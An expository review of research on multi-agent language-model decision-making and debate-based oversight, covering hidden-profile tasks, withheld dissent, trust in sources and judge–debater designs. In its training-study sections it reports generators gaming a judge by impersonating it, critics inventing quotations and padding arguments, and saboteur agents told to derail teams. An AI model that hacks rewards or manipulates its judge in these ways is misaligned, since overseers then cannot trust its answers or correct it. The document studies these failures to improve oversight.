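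Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members' facts pointed to two different wrong candidates, but they found no benefit. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested the idea again with more control over who disagreed. Participants studied partial information about four applicants for an airline pilot job and stated a preference. The researchers then formed groups of three based on those preferences.

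| Group before discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Members preferred different wrong candidates | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one preferred the best candidate | 62% |
| All members had every fact | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when no member started out preferring the best candidate. Groups with dissent mentioned 71% of the available facts and talked for 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed from the start mentioned 54% and talked for 15 minutes. These dissenters were sincere, unlike the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments. The 62% figure is harder to interpret, because people who preferred the best candidate on partial evidence may also have been better judges.

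### Language models with scattered facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The facts they all share make two towns, one across a bridge and one beyond a tunnel, look better than a hill whose walking trails are blocked by mud. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. These facts rule out the bridge only when combined. The other two agents hold facts about a supply truck and a fire that together rule out the tunnel.

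Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro groups did best, at 67.1%, but a single Gemini 2.5 Pro agent with all the facts scored 98.1%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. Models that reasoned well individually did not reliably do well in groups.

Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 tasks to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. In one version, a separate agent summarised the disclosed facts each round. In another, every agent's first message included everything it knew.

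| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with summaries | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Full disclosure in the first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting them to share what they knew. The gains are probably larger than they would be across the whole benchmark, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly on these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0% on all 65 tasks in the benchmark.

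Asking agents to disclose their information worked less well than forcing them to. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 23.3% with ordinary instructions, 36.7% when told that agents might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything. Adding one agent told to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. An assigned dissenter may prevent hasty agreement, but it can also disrupt a group that was already sharing its facts.

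Splitting facts among agents can lower success even without a tempting wrong answer. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took decisions from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified the facts each one required. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when each agent held one of those facts than when a single agent held them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when agents had to find the facts in longer source documents. Full disclosure is therefore harder in ordinary work than in HiddenBench, because an agent may not know which of its many facts matter.

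An agent might not use a fact it has received. Chu and Shen sent an agent a compressed table of 1,024 entries and asked for one of them. It answered correctly in 22 of 25 cases, and in all 25 when allowed to reason for longer.

### When agents disagree but say nothing

An agent may keep back its opinion as well as its facts. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with the answers they gave to a separate private question. They modelled the result with three rates:

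- The withholding rate, c, is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- The internalisation rate, a, is how often an agent that does this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, γ, measures how much more often reconsideration leads to the right answer than to the wrong one.

If nearly everyone is wrong, the small share of agents with the right answer is multiplied in each round by

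1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

Suppose a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the correct minority grows by 16% per round. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17% per round. The critical withholding rate is γ / (γ + a), or about 55%. Above that rate, a group that starts out almost entirely wrong cannot recover this way.

Experiments on hidden profiles broadly fitted the model. Discussion helped less as withholding rose above a group's critical rate, and instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding. But when Mansuri and colleagues forced four language models to state their private answers, only GPT-4o mini improved noticeably. The other three models' public answers already matched their private ones, so there was little hidden dissent to reveal.

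Models that reason at length before answering withheld less dissent, but they more often adopted the majority's answer in private and mostly shared facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o mini disclosed decisive evidence more often but used it less well. The mathematical model underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority because it tracks only answers, while groups recovered when private clues reached them.

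### Why one level of trust cannot suit every source

An agent that reveals a decisive fact still needs the others to believe it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, describes two tests with opposing implications. In one, a hidden profile, four agents discuss two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then vote. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 reached a majority for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

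The lower scores are very poor. If four agents each tossed a coin, at least three would vote for the better option 31% of the time.

In the other test, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the listener that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlap, so a false report eventually contradicts an honest one. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

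Groups do badly on the hidden profile if they ignore a lone source, but trusting such a source too readily hurts a listener's performance on the scout test. Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical or more trusting in general would fix one failure and worsen the other.

In a hypothetical case, an agent hears reports that nobody else can confirm, half from an honest specialist and half from a liar. The specialist's reports are true 95% of the time and the liar's 20% of the time. The agent has to decide whether each report is true.

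| Policy | Correct about the specialist's reports | Correct about the liar's reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | 95% | 20% | 57.5% |
| Reject every report | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Believe only the specialist | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Believing a random share of all reports would give an average between 42.5% and 57.5%, and only a policy that distinguishes between the sources can do better.

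Comparing reports can expose a false one in the scout test because the reports overlap. In a hidden profile, only one agent has each decisive fact, so no other agent can confirm it. A listener that trusts only corroborated claims would catch the lying scout but also reject the facts that point to Anna. To accept those facts, it needs other grounds for trust, such as the source's track record or a document it can inspect.

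Anthropic did not test what happens when the same model becomes more sceptical, so the trade-off remains an argument. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, but this does not contradict the argument, because a model can become better at judging sources without becoming more or less trusting overall.

Anthropic proposes conditional trust as the remedy, supported by institutions like those people use. In markets, concern for reputation discourages manipulation. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness, and peer reviewers raise objections to an author's claims. These arrangements reward honest disclosure and penalise deception without requiring each person to be an excellent judge of truth.

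AI agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Parts of a reputation system may be feasible, since *Who Convinced Whom?* found that models already give weight to a peer's stated record. But someone would have to keep those records accurate and decide what happens to an agent's reputation when an operator copies the agent or gives it another job. Anthropic did not test any of these institutions.

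Prescribed roles made little difference when Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. One prompt only told agents to form teams. Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, and a third appointed one agent as chief executive. All three prompts led to bad games, which would have made any benefit from roles hard to see. The choice of model, however, clearly affected how agents worked together. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left many contributions unmerged, while Sonnet 5 merged most of them even though its agents often worked on the same files. The roles divided the work but did not give agents different evidence or a better way to judge one another's claims.

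### Compromise and deference to an expert

Identifying a reliable member may not help if the others treat that member's view as one opinion among many. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents, one of which received the expert information. Each team talked for four rounds. In two tasks, the team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, a hidden profile, it ranked four candidates for student body president. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o mini.

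The table gives each ranking's total error, found by adding up how many places each item was from its correct position. Lower is better.

| Task | Expert alone | Team that did not know who the expert was | Team that knew | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

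Telling the agents which of them was the expert hardly helped on the survival tasks, even though the other agents were prompted to adopt the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion was not harmful in itself. Earlier studies found that human teams usually do as well as their expert once they know who it is.

The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one discussion of the Moon task, the expert gave specific reasons for not ranking a portable heater higher. Another agent acknowledged those reasons but proposed moving it up to about eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student president tasks, teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further behind the expert, while teams whose non-experts deferred more came closer. These are correlations, so they do not prove that the compromises caused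 the errors.

Compromise moves a team further from its expert's answer as the team grows. Suppose an expert correctly ranks an item 13th, everyone else ranks it 3rd, and the team takes the average. A team of two ranks it 8th, five places off. A team of four is off by 7.5 places, and a team of eight by 8.75. Consistent with this, Pappu and colleagues found that larger teams fell further behind their expert on all three tasks.

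Averaging also limits the damage from a hostile member. If everyone else correctly ranks an item 3rd and a saboteur ranks it 13th, the average is off by 2.5 places in a team of four and 1.25 in a team of eight. In the two survival tasks, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team do badly, but the teams' results barely worsened. The researchers suggest that the agents' tendency to compromise reduces a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's.

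The evidence for this protection is weak because it comes from three runs per condition and a team with no expert. It does not show how a team that had learned to defer to experts would respond to a saboteur posing as one. Averaging is the opposite of conditional trust because it gives all members the same influence, regardless of what they know or intend.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. When they named an expert, they chose the model that did best on that question.

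| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to follow | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (specialist science) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

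The paper's main result, that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, comes from comparing the uninformed team with the last column. That standard is demanding because the team would have to recognise the right answer every time, even when a model reached it by a lucky guess. Compared with the best single model, the uninformed team was only 0.5 to 2 points behind on four tests, but 10.5 points behind on MATH-500.

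Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, so these agents could make some use of expertise. However, picking the expert for each question required the answer key. A working system would have to pick the expert another way, such as by each model's past results on similar questions.

Agents may find it easier to act on knowing who holds which facts than on knowing who is the best judge. In another version of the student president task, each agent had private facts about one candidate. Telling the team who knew about whom reduced its error from 5.0 to 3.8. A single agent with all the facts had an error of 2.6.

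### Why early yielding and refusal to listen both cost more

When agents have the same information, refusing to yield at least preserves the round 0 vote, which is often right. In the hiring example, refusing to yield preserves a unanimous mistake. Yielding early is just as harmful, because an agent that accepts Ben before mentioning Anna's other strengths keeps that evidence out of the discussion. Another copy of the model could reconstruct a lost argument about a mathematics problem, but not a fact it has never seen.

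An agent can safely change its answer once the others have its evidence. Li and colleagues tested a procedure in which agents share evidence before voting. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the same 18 tasks as before, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents were not told that their information differed, but each agent in HiddenBench has few private facts, so two rounds could cover most of them.

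A discussion with more facts to cover needs a way to choose who speaks next. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, built a controller that detects when confidence is high but there is little new evidence. It can then prompt the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer, or the agent that has spoken least to share a new fact. The controller works without access to the correct answer, and it improved accuracy over fixed speaking orders on hidden-profile tasks.

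A similar approach worked for people in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of 138 three-person groups doing a hidden-profile hiring task. A language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quieter members and raised a counterargument when a group agreed early. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5%, although the model had not seen the candidates' ratings or the correct choice.

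All these procedures assume that what people or agents disclose is true. The member who disagrees most will sometimes be lying, so a group that gives that member the floor still needs a way to check claims that only one member can make.

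## What oversight designs need from separate roles

A separate judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, can check an agent's claims. Agents in the experiments described so far usually debate to improve their shared answer, but in debate for oversight, two debaters argue for opposite answers so that the judge can choose between them. The debate succeeds if the judge chooses correctly, whether or not the debaters agree. Such designs rely on role separation, which means giving the agents that propose, criticise and judge separate tasks, incentives, contexts or models.

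### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

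In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and the losing agent cannot answer. An agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, because the debate is meant to follow one line of argument to its end.

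A short debate can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to investigate. Suppose Alice overstates how many prime numbers are below one million, and Bob knows the right count. Alice has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of these counts must be wrong, so Bob points to it and Alice has to split that half the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

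Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. This depends on several assumptions:

- The judge can assess the final disputed statement correctly, even if the truth conflicts with the judge's existing beliefs.
- The debaters can't fake the evidence. They can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.
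- An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument.
- Training produces debaters that play the game nearly as well as possible.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters that surpass them at persuasion and deception.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from the debaters' pixels when the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the judge's accuracy was 74.4%. Naming a digit in advance made lying harder because the liar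 could no longer switch to a different wrong digit during the debate.

### Judges with and without the evidence

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for opposite answers to a question about a story. A program marked any quotation that matched the text, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those quotations.

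The main comparison was consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer was wrong half the time. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. A skilled liar faces an opponent in debate but not in consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors human judges made in an earlier consultancy study arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

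Debate did not fully make up for the judge not having the story. A model judge scored 76% with debate and 92.5% when it could read the story. Khan and colleagues also expected debate to depend on verified quotations, because without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story to support its answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In six of them, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it beat letting the judge answer alone much less consistently. On text questions with no hidden information, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the debaters also used.

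Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore seems to have come from providing evidence the judge would otherwise have lacked. Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the experimenters make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. A model that chose its own answer would usually be right more than half the time.

For this reason, Kenton and colleagues also examined debates and consultancies in which one model defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions with no hidden information, the model's choice was right 84% of the time. In consultancy, where the model argued alone, it persuaded the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent who argued for the other answer made the judge slightly less accurate when the first model was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

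A hypothetical case shows why adding an opponent can be worthwhile even if average accuracy barely changes. Suppose the first model is right 84% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 90% of the model's right answers and rejects 20% of its wrong ones. With an opponent, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones. The judge's overall accuracy rises only from 78.8% to 79.4%, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 14.5% to 10.1%. This matters in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

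### Training debaters and testing newer judges

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on story questions with assigned answers and reported that judges became more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used hard mathematics problems. A generator writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remaining share. One model plays and learns from both roles, while the judge stays the same.

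Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained commentary that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability is probably worth more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a designer with no answer key would not know when to stop training.

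The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its word count. When they made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from the generator's solution. Replies from the generator partly compensated for the weaker judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied models with no special training for debate. A proposer solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with its answer. The study scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers. For three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy in which the proposer argued for its own answer. For the other two pairs, the critic made no clear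 difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking before 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but before only 16% to 31% of them with a critic.

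Human judges may benefit from debate more reliably than model judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while consultancy produced no improvement. Because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, some of the rise may be a return to that level. Among model judges with no assigned initial belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance.

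### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob wins because he knows which half of the range has the wrong count. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where Bob knows an argument is wrong but cannot find the error.

Suppose Alice, in a debate with Bob, falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A quick test can show both of them that it has factors, but finding one could take an impractical amount of computing. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If the rules require him to say which, he can only guess, and Alice will probably win. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

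Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for whether those claims are true.
3. Alice chooses one of the claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until it reaches something a person can judge.

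Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which. For each range, Bob can give the claim that it contains no factor a 90% chance of being true. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points off and she earns little. His estimates can still reflect that one of the ten claims is false, and therefore that the number is not prime.

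Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can on average defeat a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most

ρ × ε,

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the proof fails.

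The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments as too delicate. The theorem also concerns idealised debaters, and the researchers had to fix an error in an earlier version by changing the definition of stability. The protocol's main contribution to role design is a critic that does not have to take the opposite side. Bob can give a true claim a high probability, and he gains nothing by denying it if Alice has a stable argument.

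### What a concession costs

Suppose a proposer writes 100 software patches, of which 60 work and 40 are faulty. A critic, working alone, finds real faults in 30 of the faulty patches and raises mistaken objections to 10 of the working ones. The proposer replies to all 40 objections. A judge then rejects only the patches the critic still objects to.

The table compares four possibilities. In the last, the critic must object to every patch, and the judge decides which objections are sound. The judge upholds 90% of the objections based on a real fault and dismisses 80% of the rest.

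| What the critic does | Working patches rejected | Faulty patches accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its first verdict | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Withdraws 9 of the 10 mistaken objections and 1 of the 30 sound ones | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Withdraws 80% of its objections, regardless of merit | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| Has to object to every patch | 12 | 11 | 23 |

Concession helps when the critic responds to the merits of the reply. If the critic instead gives way to the proposer's confidence or persistence, the judge loses most of the sound objections and accepts 92 of the 100 patches. Only 63% of those work, which is hardly better than accepting all 100 without review. A transcript that ends in agreement looks much the same in both cases, so the judge needs the critic's original verdict and the reasons for it.

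Forcing the critic to object stops it from conceding for social reasons, but it wastes effort because the judge has to examine all 100 objections, 70 of which have no real fault behind them. The result also depends heavily on the judge. A judge that dismissed only 60% of the baseless objections would reject 24 working patches and make 33 mistakes in total.

### Fixed sides or freedom to concede

Fixed sides guarantee that the judge hears a case against the proposer, which is useful because models tend to drift towards agreement. Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to hold a consistent position, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise express the same view in different words. An assigned opponent may also be more useful here than devil's advocates were in Nemeth's groups, because the judge has no position of its own to defend.

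The main argument for letting debaters concede is that fixed sides make one of them argue for something false. In Irving and colleagues' original proposal, both debaters may choose the same answer, so the game never requires an agent to deceive the judge. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that a debater forced to oppose a right answer can also talk the judge out of it.

Telling a critic that it may concede has little effect if conceding lowers its reward. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, one version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. It developed the same habits as a critic told to attack, including complaining about ambiguous wording. Preliminary experiments that allowed draws did no better than training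 without a critic.

The obvious alternative, rewarding the critic for telling the truth, is difficult without an answer key. Kenton and colleagues found that even with one, a critic learned to recognise right and wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict.

Elasky and colleagues' design is a promising compromise for checking individual answers. The critic decides whether it agrees before the debate begins and cannot change sides afterward. It never has to oppose an answer it considers right, and the proposer cannot pressure it into agreeing. The critic may also miss a good reason to change its mind, but that probably mattered little in these experiments. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge's score, so a single independent criticism provided nearly all the benefit.

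Fixed opposition is easier to justify during training, where the critic's job is to make exploiting the judge a losing strategy. It still needs restrictions such as word limits, and a judge that can reject false objections.

### When the judge resembles the model it judges

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity by asking whether two models agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict:

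similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each sampled an answer from its probabilities for the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, for a chance agreement of 52%. If the observed agreement is 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

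A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. The measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, unlike some earlier measures that checked only whether both models were wrong. For two equally accurate models that give definite answers to two-option questions, the score equals the correlation used to calculate the effective number of independent voters. At a score of 0.5, two such models count as only 1.33 independent voters.

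Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to calculate how similar each judge was to the models it judged. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model scored 51%.

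Models similar to the judge may score well partly because they are accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge is therefore not independent of the proposer just because it has a different name, although the correlation does not prove that similarity causes the favouritism.

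The researchers also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study cannot show whether the trend has continued. If it has, mixing today's best models will provide less protection than the number of developers suggests, and designers should measure the overlap in errors on their own tasks.

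### Separations that affect what the judge learns

The proposer and critic should not both be rewarded when the judge accepts an answer. In the training study by Kenton and colleagues, the same model played both roles, and opposed rewards were enough to produce useful criticism. Role descriptions had much less influence than the rewards. The reward overrode a prompt telling the critic to be fair, and led generators to solve problems correctly even when a prompt told them to give wrong answers.

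Agents, whether critics or judges on a panel, should reach their first verdicts without seeing one another's. Carro and colleagues formed panels from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and gave some of the copies a false belief about the topic. After watching a debate, panels that had to reach consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy, while panels that voted without discussion ended at 53.8%. Human judges' accuracy also did not improve when they discussed the debate with one another, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

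Agents in separate contexts should reach their verdicts without seeing each other's, but the judge can still see the evidence. The judge in the story experiment did much better when it could read the story. It makes sense for researchers to hide documents from a judge when they want to imitate a gap in knowledge, but an overseer should normally receive any evidence it can use.

Giving a role a different model helps if that model makes different mistakes and is good enough at the task. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from several models, but lowered it slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, in panels of seven copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, but other experiments suggest that the models mattered more. For critics, ability matters more than difference, since the critics that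 helped in the study by Elasky and colleagues were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

The agent that proposes an answer should not have the power to approve it, and the judge must make its own decision rather than repeat the critic's verdict. In the successful pairs studied by Elasky and colleagues, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's. This is a good result if the critic is honest, but it doesn't show whether the judge could resist a skilled and dishonest one.

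Who can enforce this separation depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can decide which of them may approve an action. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, so no one organisation can impose the separation on the others' agents. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can still control its own approvals, but it cannot ensure that the agents it deals with have an independent critic or judge.

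Agents do not need distinct voices for oversight to work. Personas and tone change few of the errors that agents make, and Yao and colleagues found that making a judge more or less agreeable hardly affected accuracy. Style can also interfere with oversight. Kenton and colleagues' trained critic used bold text and emphatic language when allowed 150 words, and it occasionally dominated the debate. A plain, uniform format for objections would remove some of these distractions without making the critic less independent.
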